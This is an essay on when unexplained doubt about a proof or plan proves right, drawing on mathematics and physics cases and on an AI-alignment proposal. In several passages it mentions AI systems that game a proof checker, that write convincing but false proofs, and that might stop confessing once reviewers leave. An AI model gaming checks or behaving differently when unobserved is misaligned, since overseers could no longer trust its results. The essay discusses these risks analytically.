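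Morris Hirsch of Berkeley was unconvinced by the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, though he identified no specific error. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994), by Atiyah and colleagues, he asked whether any expert claimed to have read and verified the whole proof, called it "overwhelmingly probable" that so many pages contained mistakes, and repeated a rumour that some of the mathematicians assigned a part had never finished it. In the same collection, Saunders Mac Lane treated the classification as complete but mentioned that a small part, on certain "thin" subgroups, was still unpublished.

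That small part was a serious gap concerning the quasithin groups, on which Geoffrey Mason had left a long manuscript incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a proof that filled two volumes and about 1,200 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that the original proof had left out because of a miscalculation. Solomon was also working on a second, more orderly version of the whole proof, which he had begun with Gorenstein and Richard Lyons. Its first volume appeared in 1994.

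Hirsch was right that the pages contained mistakes and right to take the rumour seriously, but the theorem is true. Whether his doubt counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on whether he doubted the proof or the result. Anna should make the same distinction. She may be right that some step of the confession rule is faulty even if the company can repair the plan. Finding that step would not establish the much larger claim that no plan of this sort will work.

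Plain false alarms are harder to find in print because the doubter has nothing to publish. In a footnote, Hirsch recalls twice seeing a reliable mathematician come to doubt George Birkhoff's accepted proof of Henri Poincaré's conjecture about ring-shaped regions. Each worked hard to correct the proof, or had students try, and eventually found that Birkhoff had been right.

A lack of suspicion among experts can be just as misleading. Carl Friedrich Gauss's 1799 proof that every polynomial equation has a solution relied on the claim that a certain kind of curve must leave any region it enters. He remarked that nobody, to his knowledge, had ever doubted this. The claim was true, but Hirsch reports that mathematicians did not prove it until 1920. Jeremy Gray, another contributor to the collection, adds that two of the leading mathematicians of the 1880s judged Poincaré's prize essay on celestial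 mechanics and missed a major mistake, which Poincaré later found himself.

### The Academy that stopped reading

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences acted on its suspicion of attempts to square the circle by resolving to examine no more of them. It also stopped examining trisections of the angle, duplications of the cube and perpetual motion machines. Squaring a circle means constructing a square of exactly the same area in a finite number of steps, using only a ruler and compass. The Academy had received a great many attempts and had never found a correct one. It also thought refusing was kinder, since people had neglected their livelihoods to pursue a prize that did not exist.

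In 1775 no member of the Academy could have proved that squaring the circle is impossible. Johann Lambert had recently shown that π is not a fraction, but that wasn't enough, because a ruler and compass can also produce lengths that aren't fractions, such as √2. Every length they can produce from a given unit is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any such equation. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so the square would need a side of √π, which nobody can construct.

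The rule therefore never made the Academy reject a correct squaring of the circle. Its members were also lucky in their choice of problem. Since antiquity, nobody had constructed a regular polygon with a prime number of sides other than the triangle and the pentagon. An academy that inferred from two thousand years of failure that no others were possible might well have added such polygons to its list. But in 1796 Gauss showed that one can construct a regular polygon with 17 sides.

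The Academy had better evidence about circles than anyone had about polygons, because it had examined many attempts and found each one wrong. Its rule was also mild. The Academy refused to read new attempts but did not rule that their authors were mistaken, and anyone who did square the circle could have taken the proof elsewhere. The members mainly wanted to save time, just as Aaronson offered his money partly so that he could stop answering emails.

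### What a suspicious reader notices

Two years before the bet, Aaronson had tried to write down what he relies on to judge such claims. *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* responded in January 2008 to questions about a preprint on graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks have the same structure. Aaronson had not read the preprint and said only that it somehow failed to cross his threshold of plausibility, whereas an earlier paper giving a fast test for prime numbers had crossed it. Three commenters thought the new preprint looked good, and then its author retracted it. The test for primes was correct. Two cases are very few, but they include a sound paper that he accepted, not only a rejection.

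Several of Aaronson's signs concern presentation. The paper isn't written in TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. It opens with a promise of a proof and ends with a report that the method seems to work. It spends pages on material that any competent reader knows, or dwells on the philosophical importance of the result. Aaronson estimated that the TeX test alone, petty as it sounds, caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, and he could name only a couple of people with real breakthroughs who failed it. If that is roughly right, a check that takes a second gave very strong evidence that a claimed breakthrough was wrong when it failed.

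Other signs require some thought about the argument. It may contradict a known impossibility result, or imply something much stronger that is false. The techniques may also look too weak for the problem. Aaronson compares this to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then told that you are in Beijing. You see Chinese signs and can't immediately disprove the claim, but you never crossed an ocean. He calls this test the hardest to apply and often the decisive one. A commenter claimed that the paper on primes failed three of the ten tests, including this one. Aaronson disagreed, so two informed readers could apply the same list to the same paper and get different results.

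The later list of eight signs is specific to P≠NP. Some entries, such as the missing sequence of lemmas and theorems, came out of the argument over Deolalikar's paper, so we cannot use that paper to test the list. The first entry is that the author should be able to say at once why the proof breaks down for easy relatives of k-SAT such as XOR-SAT. Aaronson was fairly sure that every attempt he had seen failed this check. This entry has a firmer basis, because an argument that also proves something false must contain an error, even if nobody has found it yet.

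Aaronson's warning about descriptive complexity rested on less evidence. When the complexity theorist Paul Beame asked which earlier failures he had in mind, Aaronson recalled one from the late 1990s, seemed to remember another, and allowed that he might be "multiplying a single example." Albert Atserias objected that the warning was unfair to the field, whose experts routinely handle its subtleties. Aaronson agreed that it was unfair in the way that airport profiling is unfair, but maintained that it was informative alongside other signs. What an expert calls long experience may be one or two remembered cases, so it is worth asking Anna, too, which cases she has in mind.

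Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call the overall impression a proof gives its "smell", and use Aaronson's ten signs as examples of a bad smell. They think smell is informative because mathematicians with good intuition tend to write largely correct proofs with fixable errors, while those without it tend to leave superficial problems throughout. A reader can therefore judge the author's competence before checking any steps. A good smell includes a sense of why the result is true and which part of the argument overcomes the main difficulty. If the strategy is clear, a sign error in one calculation probably won't invalidate the whole proof.

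Judging a proof by whether it seems suspicious also lets errors through. Klowden and Tao note that mathematicians often accept plausible arguments with very little checking and save their scepticism for surprising ones. As papers grow past a hundred pages, referees cannot check every line and rely too much on whether the argument seems right.

### When the author is an AI

All this assumes that a person who reasons badly will also write badly, which doesn't hold for AI. Klowden and Tao point out that developers train language models to produce text that looks as much like a correct proof as possible. A model can therefore write a proof that seems flawless but claims, for instance, that all odd numbers are prime. No human author who gets the tone and layout of a research paper right makes that mistake, and a reader who relies on how a proof reads would miss it.

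Their term "odorless" refers mainly to a different worry. An AI trained only to satisfy a proof checker might produce proofs that are correct but unsatisfying, because they lack the motivation and explanation that human authors provide. A reader who distrusts such a proof because it gives no sense of understanding, as Erdős distrusted Vázsonyi's decision tree, would raise a false alarm. So AI can make a mathematician's suspicion less useful, because wrong proofs would arouse it less often and correct proofs more often.

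*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026), a small study, examined where errors occur in well-written proofs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-range Google model, wrote eight proofs in answer to three questions from working mathematicians' own research. None was correct. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee confirmed none of the 22 citations as invented, though they could not resolve six. But every proof depended on at least one claim that the model did not justify. In one, the model asserted that two mathematical objects were equivalent and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The question had been designed to test that claim, which was false, and the rest of the proof followed correctly from it.

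Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then tried to automate the suspicion. Their program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a second AI model judged whether each one hid an important unproved claim. The second model confirmed five such claims in four of the eight proofs, and all five were real. In the other four, the model that wrote the proofs had used no telltale phrase. It had applied a genuine theorem or a familiar rule where it does not hold, which a reader can notice only by knowing its conditions and checking whether the case meets them.

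The researchers emphasise that eight proofs from one mid-range model are very little evidence, and that stronger models may fail differently. Also, every proof in the sample was wrong, so the study couldn't test whether the program raises false alarms on sound proofs, and we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from its perfect score on the claims it confirmed. Human mathematicians often write "it is well known that" too, and they are usually right.

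### Letting a computer check

With a proof checker, mathematicians don't have to rely on suspicion to judge the steps of a proof. Someone writes the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and the software checks that each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines. The software can handle long proofs, so it can settle a doubt like Hirsch's about a proof with too many pages for any one person to verify.

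Such checking is more necessary now that AI can produce proofs quickly. After the Deolalikar affair, Aaronson warned that the community could not repeat its week of intensive reading if proofs of that quality arrived several times a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that no reader could detect by intuition. The post also warns against relying on the phrase "checked in Lean" alone. Lean has had a bug in its core, and an AI rewarded for passing the check may find a way to pass without proving what it should. Readers therefore need to run certain tests on AI-written code, and for many of the OpenAI papers nobody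 had yet run them systematically.

Even a perfect checker certifies only the formal statement it receives. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians here mean natural numbers starting at 1. If the formal version includes 0, an AI can correctly disprove it, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the intended theorem.

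Formal verification also requires someone who can write the argument down. Mochizuki has taken up Lean, and *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a progress report from April, presents it as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it. The report includes skeletal code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki and his colleagues will have answered Scholze and Stix if they can complete that code from accepted axioms. If they get stuck, the place where it happens should show both sides what they disagree about.

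Anna's company could use Lean for only part of her problem. It could state the scoring rule formally and prove Chen's point that a list of six breaches scores the same as a list of ten. But it could not prove in the same way that the AI will keep confessing after the reviewers leave, because that depends on what the AI has learned, which nobody knows how to write down as axioms.

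## How has unexplained dissatisfaction fared in physics?

Physicists can settle a doubt by experiment as well as by proof, though the experiment may take decades to happen. Physics also has an unusually well documented case in which most physicists accepted an argument, a few distrusted it, and it turned out not to rule out what it had seemed to.

### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually gives only probabilities. If an experimenter sends many identically prepared electrons through the same apparatus, the theory gives the fraction that will go each way but doesn't determine which way a particular electron goes. Some physicists, including Albert Einstein, suspected that the electrons differ in some way the theory leaves out. These missing facts are called hidden variables.

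In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a book that gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis. It included an argument against hidden variables, and he concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible. Mermin and Schack (2018) examine this passage in *Homer nodded*. For most of the next thirty years physicists cited the proof as settling the question. In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, Mermin (1993) writes that graduate students tempted to look for a hidden-variable theory "were beaten into submission" by it.

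An example shows where the argument goes wrong. A physicist can measure an electron's spin along any direction, and in suitable units the result is always +1 or −1. Let A be the spin along one direction and B the spin along another at right angles to it. Quantum mechanics also treats the sum A + B as a measurable quantity. To measure it, the physicist points the apparatus halfway between the two directions and multiplies the result by √2, which always gives +√2 or −√2. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so the measured value of A + B can never equal a value of A plus a value of B.

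In quantum mechanics, the averages do add, however the electrons are prepared. Suppose someone prepares many electrons with their spins along the halfway direction. Measuring A + B on them gives √2 every time. Measuring A gives +1 for 85.4% of them and −1 for the rest, an average of about 0.71. B has the same average, and the two averages sum to √2, or about 1.41.

Von Neumann assumed that averages would also add within a group of electrons that share the same hidden variables. Such electrons would all give the same result, so their average is that result. His assumption therefore requires the individual results to add. Because they cannot, he concluded that no such group exists.

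Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, objected that nothing justifies assuming that an electron's values for A and B add up to its value for A + B. Measuring A, B and A + B takes three different experiments, and hidden variables only have to give the right averages over the whole mixture of electrons. Bell proved this with a model, which in simplified form gives every electron a hidden number between 0 and 1. A measurement at an angle θ to the prepared direction gives +1 if the number is below cos²(θ/2), and −1 otherwise. A and B both lie 45° from the prepared direction, so their cutoff is 0.854. An electron with the number 0.3 would give +1 for A, +1 for B and √2 for A + B. An electron with 0.9 would give −1, −1 and √2. The values don't add for either electron, but over all electrons the average of A plus the average of B is 0.854 × 2 − 0.146 × 2 = 1.41,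 which matches the √2 for A + B.

### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher trained in mathematics, criticised von Neumann's proof within a year. According to *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018), she followed a school of Kantian philosophy which held that science is possible only if every event has a cause. She therefore started with a general objection, that any proof that nature is random had to fail somewhere, and then looked for the flaw. She found it in his rule for adding averages. She argued that von Neumann could assume the rule for electrons known only by their quantum state, but not for a smaller group picked out by some further feature. Assuming it there meant assuming that no such features exist, which was what he had set out to prove.

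Hermann published this in 1935, in a short, small-print section of a long philosophical essay, and physicists went on citing the proof. Dieks has found that some of them had read her 1933 manuscript with care, contrary to the usual story that they ignored her. Paul Dirac seems not to have answered her letter, but Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker discussed a joint reply. Von Weizsäcker conceded to her that the mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables, though he thought there were good physical reasons against them. Hermann came to agree after long talks with Heisenberg, so she had accepted the proof's conclusion by the time she published its flaw.

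In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a theory that the proof was supposed to rule out. In his theory a particle always has a definite position, and a wave that obeys the usual quantum equation guides it. The outcome of an experiment depends on exactly where the particle starts, which nobody can control, so observers see the usual probabilities. Louis de Broglie had proposed a similar theory in 1927 and dropped it after harsh criticism from Wolfgang Pauli.

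Bohm's theory was a counterexample to what people thought von Neumann had proved, but it did not show which step was at fault. *Bell and von Neumann* (Bernstein, 2011) reports that Bohm's collaborator Basil Hiley told Bernstein the two of them had studied the argument for a few years and did not fully understand it until Bell explained it. Like Anna, Bohm could not identify the step he rejected, but he was in a far stronger position because he could show everyone a theory that von Neumann was thought to have ruled out.

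John Bell began with a feeling much more like Anna's. As a student in Belfast in the 1940s, he argued so hotly about quantum mechanics that he more or less accused his lecturer of dishonesty. "I hesitated to think it might be wrong," he told Bernstein, "but I knew it was rotten." His complaint was about the theory and did not at first extend to von Neumann's proof, which he could not read because it was in German. He learned of the proof from a book by Max Born, who presented it as more solid than opinion. As Bell (1982) recalls in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, he then put the question to the back of his mind and got on with more practical work, without having read the proof.

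Bohm's papers revived the question, and Bell asked a German-speaking colleague, Franz Mandl, what von Neumann had written. *Science and exile*, a history of Bohm's work, quotes Bell's later recollection of that time: "I already felt that I saw what von Neumann's unreasonable axiom was." Bell did not publish the explanation until 1966, partly because the manuscript sat in the journal's office for more than a year. He wrote that he had found no adequate analysis of the error in print, and he did not know about Hermann's.

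His practical advice in the 1982 paper was "Always test your general reasoning against simple models." The spin example takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and any of the doubters could have tried it in 1932. Chen's comparison of six confessed breaches with ten is the same kind of test.

### Did von Neumann make a mistake?

Bell called von Neumann's proof "foolish" in a magazine interview, and for decades most writers on the subject agreed. Dieks, building on work by the philosopher Jeffrey Bub, argues that they misread it. Since A and B cannot be measured together, von Neumann had to say what their sum meant. On this reading, he defined it as the quantity whose average is the sum of the two averages, and a definition cannot be false. The proof would then show that a theory with hidden variables must break the quantum rule that pairs every physical quantity with one mathematical object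 called an operator. Bohm's theory breaks that rule, so it does not contradict the proof.

Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, by adding the operators. The rule about averages is then a separate claim that may fail for electrons that share hidden variables. When von Neumann listed the assumptions that would have to be abandoned if hidden variables existed, he named those about operators and overlooked this one. Bernstein takes a third view, that what von Neumann did "is perfectly correct but it is totally irrelevant". The argument continues, with another defence of von Neumann in *Hidden Variables* (2024).

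All of them accept the algebra, and none of them thinks it rules out Bohm's theory. They disagree about what von Neumann meant to claim. Bell's suspicion was therefore sound as a judgment of how physicists had used the proof, even if it was unfair to von Neumann.

### Two doubts that proved right

Isaac Newton distrusted a feature of his own theory. His law of gravity gives the force between the sun and a planet but does not identify anything between them that carries it. In January 1693 he told Richard Bentley that he did not pretend to know the cause of gravity. A month later, in the *Original letter from Isaac Newton to Richard Bentley*, he called the idea that matter by its nature acts on distant matter through empty space "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. He wrote that gravity must have some agent, but left his readers to consider whether it was material.

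In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity supplied something like what Newton had wanted. Matter bends the space and time around it, the bending guides other matter, and changes in the bending spread no faster than light. But Newton's dislike of action at a distance had not brought him closer to that theory. It gave him no reason to expect his law to fail for any particular planet, and astronomers later found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by measurement. Historians also disagree about how strong this dislike was. *Gravity and De gravitatione* (2011) argues that Newton did believe in action at a distance, and that scholars have given one letter more weight than everything else he wrote on the subject.

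Newton disliked the idea of attraction across empty space, but he handled the doubt well. He published his law of gravitation, used it, and said openly what he could not explain. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz shared his dislike and rejected such attraction altogether. They went on explaining the planets by swirling fluids, which was a dead end.

A more recent doubt took months to settle instead of centuries. In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled the 730 km from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to Gran Sasso in Italy slightly faster than light. The measurement, based on more than 15,000 neutrinos, put their speed about 20 parts per million above that of light. Few physicists believed it, and the team itself had spent months looking for a mistake. On the day of the announcement, the laboratory's research director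 said in CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* that scientists normally invite others to examine an "apparently unbelievable result".

The doubters could support their suspicion with a well-tested theory and a specific conflict with earlier observations. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached Earth only a few hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived more than three years early. Those neutrinos had much lower energies than OPERA's, so the conflict was not decisive.

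None of this showed where the mistake was. One possible cause was the length of the pulses from CERN, which made it hard to know when a given neutrino had set out. In November the team repeated the measurement with pulses only three nanoseconds long and got the same answer. Anyone who doubted the result only because of the pulse length would then have had to accept it, even though it was wrong. According to the corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), checks that began in December showed that a timing signal was reaching the underground clock 73 nanoseconds later than it had in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February the team had traced the delay to a badly connected optical cable. Too little light was getting through, so the receiving circuit reacted late, the clock lagged, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. A small error in the clock's frequency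 partly offset this effect.

In June 2012 four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, reported neutrino flight times consistent with the speed of light. CERN's research director called this "what we all expected deep down". Despite that expectation, physicists had published OPERA's earlier faster-than-light result and repeated the measurement, and those repeated checks found a loose cable that had affected the timing.

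### Two doubts that proved wrong

A white dwarf is the remnant of a star that has run out of fuel. The pressure of its electrons holds it up against its own gravity. In the early 1930s Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar worked out that this pressure fails above a certain mass, now put at about 1.4 times that of the sun. Earlier calculations by Wilhelm Anderson and Edmund Stoner had implied a limit, but it was Chandrasekhar who obtained a unique value for it, as Physics Today's *Chandrasekhar vs Eddington* notes.

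Chandrasekhar presented the result to the Royal Astronomical Society in London in January 1935. Arthur Eddington, the leading astrophysicist of the day and a friend, spoke next and rejected it. As Universe Today recounts, he thought nature ought to have a law to stop a star "behaving in this absurd way", and he later called the limit "stellar buffoonery". According to MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute*, Eddington had been interested in the work because he hoped it would help him in a long quarrel with the astronomer Edward Milne over the structure of stars.

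Eddington did offer a technical objection, to the way Chandrasekhar had combined relativity with quantum theory, but other physicists found no merit in it. He also understood better than most that, under the theory, a heavy enough star would keep shrinking until its gravity trapped its own light. He took this as proof that the theory was wrong somewhere. Astronomers have since found many such objects and call them black holes.

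Eddington's argument against Chandrasekhar resembles one that worked in mathematics. Critics of Deolalikar's P≠NP paper noticed that his reasoning would also prove something about XOR-SAT that they knew to be false. Eddington showed that Chandrasekhar's reasoning led to a result he found ridiculous, but nobody knew that result to be false. If Anna complains about where a proposal leads, her colleagues could ask whether she knows the consequence is wrong or only finds it hard to believe.

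Pauli, whose criticism had discouraged de Broglie, made his best-known wrong prediction thirty years later. Physicists had long assumed conservation of parity, which means that physical laws are the same for left and right, so the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this for the weak force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactivity. In January 1957 Pauli wrote to a colleague, Victor Weisskopf, that he would bet a large sum that the experiments would find no difference between left and right.

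By then, Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues had done the experiment. They cooled radioactive cobalt almost to absolute zero, lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field, and counted the electrons that came out at each end. More came out opposite to the direction of the spin. In a mirror beside the nucleus, the spin would look reversed but the electrons would still fly the same way, so the mirror image would show more electrons coming out along the direction of the spin, which does not happen in real cobalt. Pauli was relieved that nobody had taken his bet.

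Pauli's confidence had been reasonable. In 1930, measurements of the same kind of radioactivity had seemed to show energy disappearing, and Bohr was willing to consider that energy is not always conserved. Pauli trusted the conservation law and suggested instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries the energy away. Experimenters detected it in 1956. Less than a year later, he relied on the same kind of principle again and was wrong.

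### Einstein's inner voice

In December 1926 Einstein wrote to Born that quantum mechanics was impressive, but that an "inner voice" told him it was not yet the real thing. Nine years later he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that the theory was incomplete. They considered two particles that interact and then fly apart. By measuring one, a physicist can predict with certainty what the same measurement on the other will show. If distant things cannot affect each other instantly, an assumption called locality, then the second particle must have had that value all along, and quantum mechanics leaves it out.

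Bohm's theory contains the missing values but violates locality, since each particle's motion can depend on where a distant particle is at the same moment. Bell wanted to know whether that was avoidable. According to *John Stuart Bell* (2014), he tried hard to construct a similar theory that was local, failed, and then derived the inequality, published in 1964, that explains why.

A version from 1969 by John Clauser and three colleagues is the easiest to follow. A source sends one particle of each pair to the left and the other to the right. The experimenter on the left measures spin along one of two directions, with results A₁ or A₂, and the one on the right does the same with results B₁ or B₂. Every result is +1 or −1. If locality holds and each pair carries its answers with it, all four numbers exist for every pair, and we can form

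S = A₁B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁ − A₂B₂ = A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

B₁ and B₂ are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is ±2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is ±2. So S is always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2.

Experimenters can measure only one product on each pair, but they can average each of the four products over separate batches and combine the averages. For a suitable pair of particles, quantum mechanics gives each average as −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the left-hand directions are 0° and 90° and the right-hand ones are 45° and −45°, three of the angles between them are 45° and the fourth is 135°. S subtracts the fourth average, so each of its four terms is about −0.71 and their sum is −2√2, or about −2.83. The size of S can therefore reach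 2√2 in quantum mechanics, but it cannot exceed 2 in any theory of the kind Einstein wanted.

Experiments since the 1970s have repeatedly found values above 2, in agreement with quantum mechanics. The results went against Einstein, but Bell had some sympathy for him. In *A Chorus of Bells* (Bernstein, 2010), Bell describes Einstein as the reasonable scientist and Bohr as an obscurantist, then adds that "the reasonable thing just doesn't work."

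Whether Einstein's inner voice was right depends on what he was objecting to. Experiments have gone against his belief that the world is local, but nobody has shown that he was wrong to think quantum mechanics leaves something out, since Bohm's theory adds something and makes the same predictions. Einstein disliked that theory, calling it "too cheap". His discomfort did lead to a precise argument, with a premise that Bell could isolate and experimenters could then test, but other physicists had much less to work with in the nine years before that argument appeared.

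### Dirac and the infinities

When physicists use quantum theory to calculate how an electron interacts with its own electric field, they get an infinite answer. In the late 1940s they developed a remedy called renormalisation. They leave out everything that happens below some very small distance, which makes the answer finite, and rewrite that answer in terms of the mass and charge that experimenters measure. Then they let the small distance shrink to zero, and the infinite parts cancel. With this method, the predicted strength of the electron's magnetism agrees with experiment to better than one part in a billion.

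Dirac, who had done as much as anyone to found the subject, disliked this until his death in 1984. He held that in sensible mathematics one may neglect a quantity because it is small, but not because it is infinite and unwanted. He looked for a better theory for decades without finding one. Early on, Born also gave the infinities as a reason to expect that the theory would be "profoundly modified", in the book that introduced Bell to von Neumann's proof.

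In the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson made much better sense of the procedure. He worked out how a theory's equations change when one repeatedly averages over the finest details and looks only at larger distances. At the scales experimenters can reach, most of the details no longer matter, and a handful of numbers, such as the mass and the charge, capture the effects of the rest. Physicists can therefore measure those numbers and make good predictions without knowing what happens at the smallest distances. On this view, the small distance in the calculation marks roughly where the theory stops being reliable, so physicists don't need to shrink it to zero.

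That answers the charge that renormalisation is an arbitrary trick, but it does not give Dirac the complete theory he wanted. It even partly supports his view, because it treats the present theory as an approximation to an unknown one. Calculations also suggest that the theory of electrons and light, taken alone, breaks down at extremely short distances. Dirac seems to have been wrong to reject the method but at least partly right that the theory was incomplete. If physicists had waited for an answer to his objection, they would have gone without their most accurate predictions for more than twenty years.

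### What the doubters had to go on

The doubters who did best could point to a conflict with something already known. Bohm had a working theory of the kind that von Neumann's proof was supposed to exclude. OPERA's critics could cite neutrinos from the 1987 supernova, whose arrival times conflicted with the faster-than-light result. In mathematics, Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP seemed to apply also to XOR-SAT, which is known to be in P. None of these conflicts showed which step had failed, but each gave other people something to check.

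Others relied on a general principle, with mixed results. Relativity gave physicists good reason to doubt the OPERA result, but mirror symmetry led Pauli to expect the wrong result from Wu's experiment. Most physicists would have called both principles well established. However, experiments had tested relativity many times, including on neutrinos, while Lee and Yang had just pointed out that no one had tested mirror symmetry for the force Wu was studying. Pauli could have found this out before offering to bet. Boris also relies on a general principle when he argues that a capable AI will find an unintended way to earn any reward. Before acting on that principle, the company could ask whether anyone has examined it on systems like its own.

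Newton, Dirac, Eddington and the young Bell mainly felt distaste for a theory, at least at first. Unlike a mathematical proof, which either works or does not, a physical theory can predict almost everything correctly and still give way to a deeper one, and over a long enough period most have. Anyone who feels that the current theory is not final will therefore probably be right eventually, just as anyone who bets against every claimed proof of P≠NP will usually win. Three of the four could be scored as successes on that basis, but such a feeling deserves credit only for what it predicts beyond the theory's eventual replacement, and Newton's predicted very little.

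Alignment proposals have something in common with both fields, because the argument for a proposal may combine steps that a mathematician could check with assumptions about how a real system will behave. Von Neumann's proof also combined the two. Its fault was in an assumption that looked too harmless to examine, so checking only the algebra would not have revealed it.

### Why the famous cases give no success rate

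The hits and misses above can't be used to estimate how often a physicist's hunch is right, because the record is selective. People remember a doubt when its target was famous and the doubter was proved right, or when the doubter was so eminent that even their mistakes became good stories, as happened with Eddington and Pauli. A junior researcher who felt uneasy about a sound paper for a week and then accepted it left no record.

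Unexplained doubts can seem far more reliable than they are if history books favor the ones that proved right. Suppose physicists have 1,000 unexplained doubts, of which 100 are right. If history books record 30 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, a reader will find that 30 of the 39 recorded doubts, or 77%, were right, compared with 10% of all the doubts.

Correct doubts can also go unrecorded. Some of the students whom von Neumann's proof discouraged may have sensed that something was wrong with it, but if they moved on to other topics, their doubts were lost along with the mistaken ones. Bell himself had dropped the question, and if Bohm had not published in 1952, it might never have become known that Bell found quantum mechanics rotten as a student in Belfast.

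Even the doubts on record are not equally good evidence. Pauli wrote his letter about parity before he knew the result, so it shows what he believed at the time. Bell described his student feelings to Bernstein in 1989, long after he had become known for criticizing the proof, and people tend to improve such stories as they remember them. Bernstein's two essays also word the remark about rottenness differently.

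More anecdotes would not help, because they would have been selected in the same way. To measure how often doubts are right, someone has to fix a list of claims in advance, record everyone's doubts about all of them, and then find out which claims were sound. Researchers have done this by asking scientists to forecast which published experiments will replicate.

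## Is it rational to reject a proposal without finding its flaw?

Anna's colleagues might tell her that she can't reject a plan while accepting every step of the argument for it. Philosophers can offer her a reply, because they have long faced arguments that nobody has convincingly refuted, even though their conclusions are absurd.

### Moore's reversal

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. So if a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise is false, and someone can know this without knowing which one. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore turned this against sceptics in the first half of the 20th century. A sceptic might argue as follows:

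1. You know that you have hands only if you can rule out that you are dreaming.
2. You cannot rule out that you are dreaming.
3. Therefore you do not know that you have hands.

Moore was more certain that he knew he had hands than he was of the sceptic's two premises, so he concluded that a premise was false. He and the sceptic agree that nobody can consistently accept both premises and still claim to know that they have hands. They disagree about whether to give up a premise or the claim to knowledge, and logic alone does not settle that.

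Thomas Kelly defends Moore's side in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of a 2005 paper. Kelly uses the philosopher David Lewis's term "Moorean fact" for something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. One example is that things move. Zeno of Elea argued about 2,500 years ago that nothing does, and philosophers may still not have fully resolved his arguments, but few think they should persuade anyone.

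According to Kelly, people who search an argument and find no flaw must judge whether it has none or whether they weren't well informed or sharp enough to see it. When the argument concludes that nothing moves, the second explanation is clearly better. Kelly writes that if this is dogmatism, it is an unusually modest kind, because people who reason this way are doubting their own abilities. The sceptic, by contrast, insists that an argument that looks flawless is probably flawless.

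One rule Kelly considers is never to give up a belief because of an argument when you know the belief better than you know at least one of the premises. By that standard Anna is in a weak position, because she believes the confession rule will fail but probably doesn't know this better than she knows, for instance, that the reviewers are competent.

### Sure of an error, suspicious of no step

Moore's argument had two premises, and he could at least consider both. This is harder with long arguments. Suppose the case for a plan has thirty steps, and Anna thinks each is 98% likely to hold, independently of the others. She objects to none of them, but the chance that all thirty hold is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so she should already regard the whole case as only slightly more likely to hold than not.

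Now suppose she learns from a reliable source that the conclusion is false. To keep the sum simple, suppose too that the conclusion is false whenever any step fails. How much should she now trust step 12? The chance that step 12 holds while some other step fails is 0.98 − 0.545, and the chance that at least one step fails is 1 − 0.545. Therefore

P(step 12 holds, given that some step fails) = (0.98 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.96.

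The same goes for every other step. Anna is certain that something in the argument is wrong, yet she thinks each step has only about a 4% chance of being wrong, up from 2%. If her colleagues ask her about each step in turn, she can honestly say thirty times that she doesn't reject it.

Searching helps only slowly at first. If she checks ten steps perfectly and finds them sound, each of the other twenty still has a 6% chance of being faulty. She would have to clear 28 steps before each of the last two had about a 50% chance of being faulty.

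The result depends on the calculation's assumptions. If all thirty steps rest on one shared assumption, so that they are either all true or all false, the chance that they all hold is 98%. If they are independent but each is 99.9% likely, the chance is 97%, which is why mathematicians can trust a long proof whose steps they have checked carefully. A plan with backups may also survive a failed step. So counting an argument's steps isn't enough to refute it. The calculation shows that Anna's state of mind is consistent, but it assumes she has learned that the conclusion is false, and she still needs some way to learn that.

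### Fantl and the useful amateur

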